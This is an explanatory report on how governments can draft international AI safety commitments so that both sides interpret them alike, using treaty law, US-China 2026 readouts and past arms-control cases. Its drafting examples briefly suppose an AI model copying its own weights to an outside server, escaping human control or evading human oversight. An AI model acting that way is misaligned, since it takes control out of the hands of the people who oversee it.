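# Drafting international AI safety commitments that both sides interpret the same way

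## What an AI safety commitment is and how two readings arise

An AI safety commitment is a text in which a government or company states what it will or will not do to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Typical subjects are testing a model before release, reporting accidents, and keeping people in charge of weapons. Some commitments are legally binding, but most are political promises. Governments and AI companies have made many since 2023, at summits, in bilateral talks, and in company policies.

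A commitment between two parties is useful only if both expect the same conduct from it, and often they do not. Two parties have a *divergent reading* of a text when they think it requires different conduct in at least one case. If one government writes "frontier model" and the other writes "advanced model", they do not have a divergent reading as long as both would report the same accidents. Disputes about facts are a separate problem, since two governments may agree that a "severe" accident means ten deaths and still disagree about whether a model caused them.

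### The kinds of text in use

AI commitments come in several forms, which differ mainly in who owes what to whom.

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. The main AI example is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties will owe one another a duty to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect only after five ratifications (formal acceptances), at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed it and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

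Parties to this treaty can also have different duties while reading the text the same way, because each may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, Ukraine that it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU that it will use its AI Act. These declarations are public, so each party can see what the others chose.

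A joint statement is a single text that two or more governments approve word for word, usually without meaning to create legal duties. France and China issued one on AI and global governance in May 2024. In a pair of readouts, each government publishes its own account of what the two agreed. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the United States and China did this in September 2026 when they announced a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has signed the other's account, so it is hard to say exactly what each has promised.

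Summit declarations involve many governments. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. Such texts tend to be general, and a signatory cannot easily point to anything specific that another owes it. Finally, in a company pledge, a firm makes promises to the public or to the governments that asked for them, as AI developers did at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

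A document's title is a poor guide to its legal force. In *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, the US State Department looks to the intent the parties express in their language. The International Court of Justice has treated a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya as a binding treaty.

### How international law reads a treaty

States have agreed on rules for interpreting treaties, which are set out in Articles 31 and 32 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States never ratified it, but the two articles also apply as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

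An invented clause shows how the rules work: "Each party shall notify the other before it deploys a frontier model." Suppose a laboratory uses a powerful new model to write code internally but does not sell it. Does its government have to notify the other party?

Under Article 31, a reader interprets the treaty in good faith, starting from the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Deploy" ordinarily means to bring into use, which favors notification. The context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty, and any document that one party produced at that time and the others accepted. If an annex contains a notification form with a box for "date of availability to customers", that would weaken the case for notification. A preamble that gives the treaty's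 purpose as early warning of AI that escapes human control would strengthen it, since a model used only internally can also escape.

A term can also have a special meaning, but only if the parties intended it. A government that claims "deploy" means commercial launch would need to show that the other side intended that meaning too.

What the parties do after signature also matters. Readers must take into account any later agreement on the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. If both governments have notified only commercial launches for three years, and each knew and accepted that the other was doing so, the narrow reading may have become the agreed one. Under a draft by the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that prepares texts on international law for the UN, the parties need a common understanding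 that they are aware of and accept, though it need not be legally binding (United Nations, 2014). An informal note that both sides accept can therefore carry much more weight than one side's private habit.

Article 32 adds the drafting record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. A reader may use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. Perhaps an early draft of the clause contained the words "including internal use" and the negotiators struck them out. That suggests they rejected the idea, unless they thought the words were unnecessary. (Article 33 deals with treaties in more than one language.)

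In this example the elements support different readings, and the two articles do not assign them weights. Dörr and Schmalenbach's standard commentary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2012), starts from the premise that no legal text can be so perfect that it never raises doubt. The rules provide a shared list of admissible arguments, but unless the parties have accepted a court or tribunal, each government applies the rules for itself.

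### Why these rules do not formally govern most AI commitments

The Vienna Convention applies to treaties between states and defines a treaty as an agreement "governed by international law". Joint statements, readouts and summit declarations usually fall outside that definition because the states issuing them do not intend to create legal obligations. A company pledge falls outside it for the further reason that a company is not a state.

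No equivalent set of rules exists for non-binding texts. The International Law Commission is working on the subject, and its drafting committee presented five draft conclusions in June 2026. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), the committee chair's statement, explains the choices behind them. The draft covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. Whether an agreement qualifies depends on what the participants intended. An express clause that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intent, but not always, because other provisions, such as one for settling disputes, may contradict the clause.

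Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the Commission, had warned against a regime that mirrors treaty law, and the committee was careful not to build one. Some members wanted the draft conclusion on states' internal rules to cover interpretation too, but the committee limited it to drafting and adoption. The committee also left private entities out of the project, so its work will probably give no guidance on company pledges.

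Participants can even disagree about whether a text is binding. Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, pointed to the Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War, from which readers drew conflicting conclusions about what the leaders had intended. A clause on legal status is easy to add and helps guard against that dispute, but it does not settle what the rest of the text requires.

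A non-binding text can still have consequences. A 2024 United Nations report on the topic reproduces conclusions that a rapporteur of the Institute of International Law, a scholarly association, drew up in 1983. Under these conclusions, a state that makes a purely political commitment is still subject to the general duty of good faith, and a state harmed by a violation may respond by any means that international law does not prohibit. The conclusions are not settled law. The Institute's members could not agree on them and published them only for information. Santalova reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that Commission members were still cautious in 2026 about what good faith implies for such agreements.

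Diplomats and lawyers will often read a joint statement much as they would a treaty, out of habit. But a government that dislikes the resulting interpretation can reply that Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties do not apply. Drafters of a non-binding text therefore have more reason than treaty drafters to settle questions of meaning in the text itself, for example by defining terms and including a way to agree on clarifications later.

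### Where two readings come from

Most divergent readings come from one of six sources. The clauses in this table are invented. A model's "weights" are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

| Source | Invented clause | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word with two senses | "Each side will announce the release of any new model." | Release means publishing the weights for download. | Release means giving any customer access. |
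| A vague degree | "Each side will withdraw a model that poses a severe risk." | Only a risk of mass deaths is severe. | A risk of large financial losses is severe too. |
| Unclear scope | "Each side will test advanced AI systems before use." | The duty covers civilian systems. | The duty covers military systems as well. |
| Silence on a case | "Each side will report the theft of a model's weights." | Only theft by people counts. | A model that copies its own weights to an outside server counts too. |
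| A translation gap | "Each side will ensure the safety of its AI systems." | English "safety" means preventing accidents. | Chinese *anquan* also covers security against attack. |
| A term that technology overtakes | "Each side will register any model that takes over 10^26 operations to train." | Only the model's own training run counts. | Operations that other models spent on producing its training data count too. |

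Some of these sources are easier for a drafter to spot than others. A careful reader can find a word with two senses before anyone signs. A vague term of degree, such as "severe", is harder to notice because the parties agree about the extremes. Both would call a risk of a million deaths severe and a risk of a spelling mistake trivial, but they may never discuss the cases in between, where most decisions fall.

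Unclear scope and silence are even harder to spot, because no single word looks ambiguous. Each side fills the gap with its own assumptions. An official from a ministry of industry may assume that a text on "AI systems" excludes military systems, while an official from a foreign ministry may assume that the text would have mentioned such a large exception. When a text doesn't mention a case, one can reasonably argue either that the parties listed everything they meant to cover or that the purpose of the clause extends to similar cases.

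Anyone who reads only one language version of a text can miss a difference in meaning between the versions. The International Law Commission found such a difference in the heading of its first draft conclusion. As Santalova recounts, the French "objet" covered both the purpose and the scope of the text, while the English "purpose" left out the scope. The members, experienced lawyers with both versions of a very short text in front of them, changed the English to "scope and purpose" after long discussion.

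The last source of differing readings is technical change, which can make a commitment ambiguous even if its wording was clear when it was signed. For example, once AI models write much of a new model's training data, the parties have to ask whether to count the computing used to produce that data. The question does not arise when a developer trains a model only on human writing. Because AI methods change within months, a commitment meant to last for years will almost certainly run into this problem.

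Some of these gaps are deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree sometimes leave the wording open so that both sides can sign. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity.

### Misreading, reinterpretation and breach

Suppose two governments promise to notify each other before a company on their territory releases a frontier model. A company then gives ten thousand selected customers access to a new model, and its government sends no notice. The other government sees only that no notice arrived, which could have very different explanations.

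The officials responsible may have believed since signing that "release" meant sale to the general public, which is an honest misreading, or at least an honest difference. Or they may have first taken the word to cover any outside customer, then adopted the narrower sense when a notice would have given a foreign competitor useful information, which is a reinterpretation. Or they may know that the duty applies and hope nobody finds out, which is a knowing breach.

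Arms control has well-known cases of the last two. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defenses. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defenses in space, announced that the treaty allowed developing and testing systems based on new technologies such as lasers. Earlier administrations had read it as banning such work on space-based systems. Better wording would not have stopped the other case, the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans such weapons and ran a large secret program anyway, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

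Some evidence helps distinguish a sincere difference in interpretation from a breach or a mistake. A government's claimed reading is more credible if it appears in an internal memo from before the dispute, or if the government would accept the same conduct from the other side. Concealment suggests a breach, while a quick correction suggests a mistake. None of this is conclusive, partly because officials can drift toward a convenient reading without noticing.

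Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a bilateral treaty, such as the violation of a provision essential to its purpose, entitles the other party to suspend or end the treaty. If that party has mistaken a misreading for a breach, its suspension will itself look like a breach. Treaty law slows this process by normally requiring a state to give notice and wait three months for objections. A non-binding commitment has no such waiting period unless its drafters include one.

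Drafting helps most with honest misreading, because both sides want to comply and lack only information about what the other expects. A definition or a worked example supplies that information. Drafting helps less with reinterpretation, where a government looking for a way out chooses among the readings that the text makes plausible. Precise wording leaves fewer of these readings and makes the rest more embarrassing to defend, but it doesn't remove the motive, and a determined government may prefer a weak argument to none.

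Clear wording does not remove the motive for a knowing breach either, since the government already understands the clause, but it can take away the government's excuse once the facts come out. If "release" expressly includes access for selected customers, the government cannot pass off the missing notice as a difference of interpretation. The other side still has to learn that those ten thousand customers have access.

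## Agreeing on one text instead of two accounts

Before drafting any clause, the parties have to decide whether to negotiate a single joint text or publish separate readouts, perhaps without showing them to each other first. A middle option is parallel statements, where each government issues its own document after the two have coordinated the important passages.

A single text does not require full agreement. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China set out their opposing views on several Asian conflicts in separate paragraphs of one document. Parallel statements suit promises that each side makes about its own conduct. In April 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Nikita Khrushchev each announced on the same day that his own country would cut back production of material for nuclear weapons, so neither had to accept the other's wording.

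The United States and China held three summits in 2026, in May, September and November, and after each one they published separate accounts of the results on AI.

### Comparing two accounts line by line

To compare two accounts, a drafter puts the matching passages side by side and, at each difference, looks for conduct that would satisfy one version and violate the other. If such conduct exists, the two versions impose different duties. If nobody can think of any, the governments have probably just worded the same duty differently.

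The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is the American account of the May summit in Beijing. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares it with the Chinese account. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) is the Chinese account of the September summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' paragraphs on AI from that summit in full. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.

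| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Could the required conduct differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in general (May) | "Strategic stability", alongside trade deals | "Strategic stability", including respect for China's core interests | Yes. A new arms sale to Taiwan fits the first and arguably violates the second. |
| The talks (September) | The countries "established" an SI Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue | No. Both governments expect a next exchange. |
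| The next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Yes. A meeting in October satisfies only the first. |
| The warning channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Not while both names cover the same technology. |
| The name of the technology (September) | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice | Only in how China writes and speaks. |

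The largest disagreement is in the first row, where both sides use the same key phrase, "strategic stability". Officials in Washington often use it to mean reducing the risk of conflict between rivals, Liu explains, and the White House presented it alongside aircraft orders and farm purchases. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave it a broader political meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". President Xi Jinping called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

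This difference could affect AI policy. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is ordinary competition under the American reading of "strategic stability," but an official using the Chinese reading could call it a departure from what the leaders agreed in May.

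The two governments also described the planned AI talks differently in May. A Chinese spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of talks on "AI protocols", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The word "protocols" suggests that the talks will produce agreed procedures, which a dialogue need not do.

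By September the two accounts were much closer. Their AI paragraphs are so similar, even in the order of the sentences, that officials probably worked from a shared draft. This makes the accounts more like parallel statements than separate readouts, although the White House posted its September *Fact Sheet* (2026) about seven hours before the time shown on the Chinese ministry's English version.

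The date is the clearest remaining difference. A meeting on November 25 satisfies the Chinese text, but it satisfies the American one only if "by November" includes November itself, and English speakers use the phrase both ways. The Russian news agency Sputnik translated it as "before November" in its Chinese-language report on the White House text, *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026). On that reading, any meeting that met the Chinese date would miss the American one. Two governments are unlikely to quarrel over a few weeks' delay to a meeting, but the same ambiguity in a deadline for reporting an accident could cause a dispute. A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by writing "no later than November 30, 2026".

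The change from "AI" to "SI" matters less than it seems, because both governments are describing the same talks and channel, but later readers may misunderstand it. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a speech by Bessent, also spells the administration's term as one word. An official who finds "SI incidents" in a file years from now could conclude that the channel was never meant for accidents with ordinary AI systems.

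The White House also said that both leaders had agreed on the new name, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing did not contradict this directly. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese original, which Zhao (2026) reported in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, the spokesperson expressed respect for the US side's *tifa*, its way of putting the matter. A government can respect a phrase without adopting it, and Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". If the White House account were right, they would be departing from an agreement each time they used the old term.

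### What neither account settles

Comparing the accounts this way reveals only where they differ, and the September texts share some gaps. For example, neither government defined "incident". Before the leaders met, Bessent had described an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to a reporter's question to the Chinese Foreign Ministry in Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). In the November speech, he said the channel was for alerting each other to serious incidents. A government that reported only serious incidents would meet that description but could still fall short of the published texts, which don't limit reporting to serious incidents.

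It is also unclear when the channel began operating. Both governments wrote only that they agreed to establish it. But in early October, the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026) quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, a US policy organization, as saying he understood that it was already running.

The September AI paragraphs also don't name the office responsible for the talks on either side. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In the 2024 AI talks between the two governments, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If a tariff dispute halts the trade consultations,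 the two governments could therefore disagree about whether the AI talks stop too.

Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. But the AI paragraphs the two governments published contain no definitions.

### Three versions of one military understanding

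Trump and Xi met for the third time on November 19, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and AsiaOne quotes him describing its scope in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

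Four invented cases show how far apart these versions are. In each, no human approves the particular decision.

| Case | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launch of a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends supply trucks to a depot. | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile. | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| In a war that a general began, drones choose and destroy a country's power plants. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
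| An AI system starts a large air attack. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first version is so broad that neither government is likely to have meant it literally. Both navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor might react too slowly. The last version is narrow enough to be plausible, but it covers only the start of an operation and would leave everything after that to machines. The middle version depends on what counts as "major", which Bessent did not explain. He also did not say what it takes for a human to be "involved", and on a loose reading, switching the system on might be enough.

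China's account does not help to choose among them. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The passage does not mention military AI. It also reports this only as something Xi said, while the same article uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan of action for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang had used much the same language about human control in October, so Xi's sentence may be standing Chinese policy rather than a result of the meeting. The leaders may well have agreed on more in private, but anyone relying on the Chinese readout alone would not know that a military understanding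 existed.

The Chinese government's accounts of Shenzhen also differ between languages. In the Chinese version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Trump proposes closer cooperation in agriculture, energy and *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence), while Xi speaks of *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence). A Chinese reader who had not followed the September exchange might think these were two different technologies. The English version omits Trump's remark. A careful comparison therefore covers every language each government has published in.

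*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of November 28, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text on it since then.

### A narrower understanding that matched

The American and Chinese accounts matched more closely after President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. The White House recorded that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and Beijing published a sentence with the same content. In October 2026, CCTV News still reported in almost the same terms that both leaders had confirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

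Both accounts present the leaders as acting together, and both concern a single decision that the two governments already regard as exceptional. An official in either capital can tell that the sentence rules out a system that launches nuclear missiles on its own. The match between the accounts suggests that diplomats agreed on this sentence in advance, even though each government wrote the rest of its readout separately.

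In the Lima sentence, the leaders affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising to act. They also left open how far AI may shape the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as by judging whether a radar signal is an attack, and they published no way of checking compliance. Even so, each side knows roughly what the other endorsed, which the public record does not show for Shenzhen.

### The Leap Day understanding

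The Leap Day deal, an understanding between the United States and North Korea, shows how quickly two accounts can diverge. After talks in Beijing, each government announced the deal in its own statement on February 29, 2012. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and would let international inspectors monitor the halt in enrichment. The United States would provide 240,000 metric tons of food aid.

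Anyone reading the two statements side by side would have seen that they differed. North Korea promised its suspension only "while productive dialogues continue", a condition missing from the American statement. The State Department described a general halt to nuclear activities at Yongbyon and said inspectors would confirm that a reactor there was out of operation, while North Korea mentioned only enrichment. North Korea also said that later talks would give priority to lifting sanctions and supplying new reactors for electricity, which the American statement left out.

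The deal failed before any of this mattered. On March 16 North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite to mark the hundredth birthday of its founder, Kim Il Sung. American officials replied that the launch would break the deal, because a rocket that can carry a satellite uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. North Korea answered that a satellite launch was peaceful and that it had promised only to stop launching missiles. The rocket took off on April 13 and broke up soon afterwards. Washington canceled the food aid, and within days North Korea declared that it was no longer bound by the deal.

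Both governments had used the phrase "long-range missile launches", so comparing their statements would not have revealed their disagreement over satellite launches. American officials said they had warned during the talks that a satellite launch would be a deal-breaker, and North Korea said it had insisted throughout that satellites were a separate matter. If both were telling the truth, each delegation went home knowing that the other disagreed.

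The Leap Day understanding could have used better wording from 2009, when the United Nations Security Council demanded that North Korea stop "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which plainly covers satellite rockets. North Korea later pointed out that the understanding did not contain that phrase, using the familiar argument that an omission must be deliberate.

Negotiating a single text might not have solved this, since both sides could have agreed to the same vague phrase. But it would have given the American delegation a natural occasion to ask for the Security Council's wording. North Korea would probably have refused, as preparations for an anniversary launch must have been well under way, and there might have been no deal. The United States would then have learned of the disagreement in February, before announcing a success, rather than in March.

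### When separate accounts are good enough

Despite these problems, governments have good reasons to publish separately, including speed. The September summit covered Iran, tariffs and two giant pandas as well as AI, and a dispute about any of these could have delayed a joint communiqué on all of them. Instead, both governments published separate accounts within about a day of the visit's end.

The other reason for separate accounts is domestic politics. Trump could choose his own name for the talks without Xi having to adopt it. In May, a joint text would have forced the two governments to agree on a sentence about Taiwan or agree to leave Taiwan out. Liu says the separate accounts created "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington could advertise deals and Beijing could advertise a doctrine.

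For some purposes, two separate accounts are enough. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation and with export controls excluded. If the parties promise only to meet and share what they know, the worst likely result of having two accounts is some confusion about dates or topics.

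Differing accounts do more harm when a government is supposed to act, or hold back, in a crisis. Suppose American commanders believe that China has given up autonomous attacks altogether, while Chinese commanders believe that their leaders have only endorsed a principle. The first automated strike by a Chinese drone would look like a betrayal to the Americans and normal practice to the Chinese, and neither side could settle the matter by pointing to an agreed text. Even under the treaty rules, one side's readout would count only if the other had accepted it, and silence is weak evidence of acceptance. Objecting in public can turn a difference in wording into a diplomatic incident, which may be why China's reply about "super intelligence" was so mild.

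Governments can avoid most of this without negotiating a full communiqué. They can agree word for word on the one paragraph that creates duties, and leave everything around it to each side's press office. For the September understanding, such a paragraph might have read:

> The two sides will hold the next exchange no later than November 30, 2026. In this paragraph, "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" mean the same technologies. Each side may publish its own account of the meeting, but this paragraph prevails wherever an account differs from it.

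The last sentence matters most because officials will keep talking about the agreement. Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding in one interview. If an agreed paragraph had existed, these would have been loose summaries that listeners could check against it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their officials write down the military understanding before then, they will have to choose one of the three scopes or find a fourth that both governments are willing to publish.

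## Deciding what to define and what to leave vague

Two governments writing a joint paragraph can't define every word in it, so they have to choose which ones to define. Sometimes they leave a word undefined even though they know they understand it differently. This deliberate ambiguity avoids a dispute at signing, but the same dispute may arise later and do more damage.

### Why negotiators leave wording open

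Drafters most often leave a term vague to get signatures. When states in the Americas negotiated a human rights convention in the 1960s, 12 of the 23 members of their regional organization allowed abortion in some cases. The convention protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) traces the words "in general" to this disagreement. The phrase left enough room for every government to defend the text at home. *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016), a compendium by a US State Department lawyer, lists 31 such devices from climate diplomacy, including punctuation.

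Negotiators may also want to postpone a dispute they expect to settle eventually. They often have a deadline, such as the last day of a summit, and wording that each side can interpret its own way lets them meet it.

Drafters may need to leave a term vague because nobody yet knows how to define it precisely. In 2024 no government could say how much help a model must give a would-be bioweapon maker before the risk counts as severe, because the tests for measuring such help were still crude. Any specific threshold written into an agreement then would quite possibly have been wrong. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that a general standard can work better than detailed rules if the parties trust the people who will apply it. Its example is the North Atlantic Treaty, which has lasted since 1949 even though it doesn't specify how much capacity to resist attack its members must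 develop. But those members are allies, and rivals can rarely count on that kind of trust.

### The evidence for and against precision

Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They say apparent violations more often result from ambiguous language, a government's lack of capacity to do what it promised, or the time that large social or economic changes take.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the "periphery" of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometers from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Some observers thought that it had been testing the limits of "periphery" and that American silence encouraged it. A maximum distance in kilometers would have removed this ambiguity.

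Precise drafting has drawbacks, and Chayes and Chayes don't recommend it in every case. States can argue that anything missing from a detailed list is allowed, and long rules can become so complex that only a few experts understand them. Chayes and Chayes base their claim that deliberate violations are rare on general familiarity with foreign affairs, because they think nobody can measure overall compliance. Clear wording also doesn't guarantee compliance. States have missed targets in the Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 agreement on air pollution, although nobody disputed what it required.

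The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan shows how a deliberate gap can cause problems later. Its water agreement set out detailed allocations but included no rule for how the two countries would share a shortage (Talozi, Altz-Stamm et al., 2019). Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the negotiators had made parts of the treaty ambiguous on purpose. Some ambiguities let each government present the treaty differently at home, and others let the parties adjust the allocations in a future crisis without renegotiating.

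In the winter of 1998–99, rainfall in the Jordan Valley dropped by 60 percent. Israel said it could not deliver the full amount of water, and Jordan insisted on it. The two governments argued in public over the room for adjustment that was supposed to help in a drought, before Israel agreed to supply the full amount.

*When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008) explains why clarifying the terms had become so difficult. Because both the politics and the water supply were unstable, clarification became entangled with the parties' wider relations. Once a disagreement passes a certain point, it can turn into a conflict very quickly, although there are early signs. This is a single case, the peace treaty survived, and nobody knows whether Israel and Jordan would have signed a treaty with a drought formula in it.

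The effect of wording on compliance is hard to measure across many countries, because governments usually save soft wording for the duties they find difficult. If they comply better with the firm provisions, those may just have been easier. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding 1991 text on how countries should set up national human rights institutions, the public agencies that monitor a government's respect for rights.

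Representatives of four such institutions drafted the Principles behind the scenes during a three-day meeting, and the full meeting adopted them without debate. The drafters had little time or information, so whether a safeguard got firm or soft wording was partly accidental. For example, they used firm wording for the power to open investigations and soft wording for the power to compel testimony, and they didn't mention protecting the institution's leaders from arbitrary dismissal.

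Linos and Pegram recorded whether institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. Among institutions founded after the meeting, they estimated that a safeguard had a 55 percent chance of adoption if the Principles left it out and a 74 percent chance if the Principles worded it firmly. There was no detectable difference between wording a safeguard softly and leaving it out. Authoritarian states responded most to firm wording, and their adoption rate rose from 42 to 81 percent.

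Authoritarian states may also have treated soft wording as permission to do less. Softly worded safeguards appeared in 64 percent of the institutions they founded before the meeting and 44 percent of those they founded afterwards. Linos and Pegram treat this result as more tentative because it compares different countries. Their "soft" category also combines vague terms with optional verbs such as "may", so the study can't isolate the effect of leaving one term undefined. Still, it casts doubt on the common hope that weak wording is better than none.

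Most treaties are fairly precise. Koremenos and Hong randomly sampled 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, and trained coders judged how easy it would be to tell whether a party was complying with each one. The coders rated 30 percent very precise, 53 percent somewhat precise, 15 percent somewhat vague and 2 percent very vague. Only 2 percent of economic agreements were rated somewhat or very vague, compared with 19 percent of security agreements and 39 percent of human rights agreements.

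Koremenos and Hong attribute the difference to how closely the parties need to match each other's conduct. If two rivals promise to reduce their missiles and one cuts far more than the other, the one that cut more may wish it had never signed. But if two countries promise to abolish child labor and one protects everyone under 18 while the other stops at 15, both still prefer the agreement to none. In the sample, agreements that required close matching had about six times the odds of a higher precision rating compared with agreements where the parties wanted different rules but did not need to match. Once the researchers controlled for this and the number of parties, whether an agreement concerned human rights no longer had a statistically significant effect on precision.

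Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, calls vagueness a rational choice by states that do want to cooperate. This can be right even though Linos and Pegram found that soft wording on human rights achieved nothing, since a vague clause may keep a coalition together without changing what any member does. Koremenos's sample shows only how states write treaties, not whether the precise ones worked better, and it leaves out political declarations, which make up most AI commitments.

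### What the AI summits obliged anyone to do

Governments have issued a non-binding declaration at each of the four AI summits since 2023.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) commits its signatories to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Each government decides for itself what is appropriate, so probably only a refusal to cooperate at all would break this promise.

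The Bletchley Declaration loosely defines its main term, frontier AI, as highly capable general-purpose models, as well as some narrower systems, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Almost every leading chatbot, including the cheap ones, now qualifies if "today" means November 2023, but only a handful of models do if it means the day someone reads the text. Nobody has had to choose between these readings because no duty depends on the definition.

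More specific work followed in a smaller group that did not include China. On the summit's last day, ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies to discuss safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same countries and the EU backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) the following May.

At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also issued a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which includes a promise about risk thresholds. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement. In the statement, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the level at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration"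 before the next summit, in France. A government that held one workshop and proposed nothing could still say it had carried out its plan, because the proposals were only an ambition.

Others described the promise more firmly. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries were agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* used the term "red lines". The statement gives two examples of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight. These examples narrow the subject but leave undefined how much help counts as meaningful. The governments had not agreed on any shared thresholds by the time they met in Paris in February 2025, and the Paris statement set none.

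That statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the EU treated its own endorsement as approval of a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The number of signatories is uncertain. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries besides the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61.

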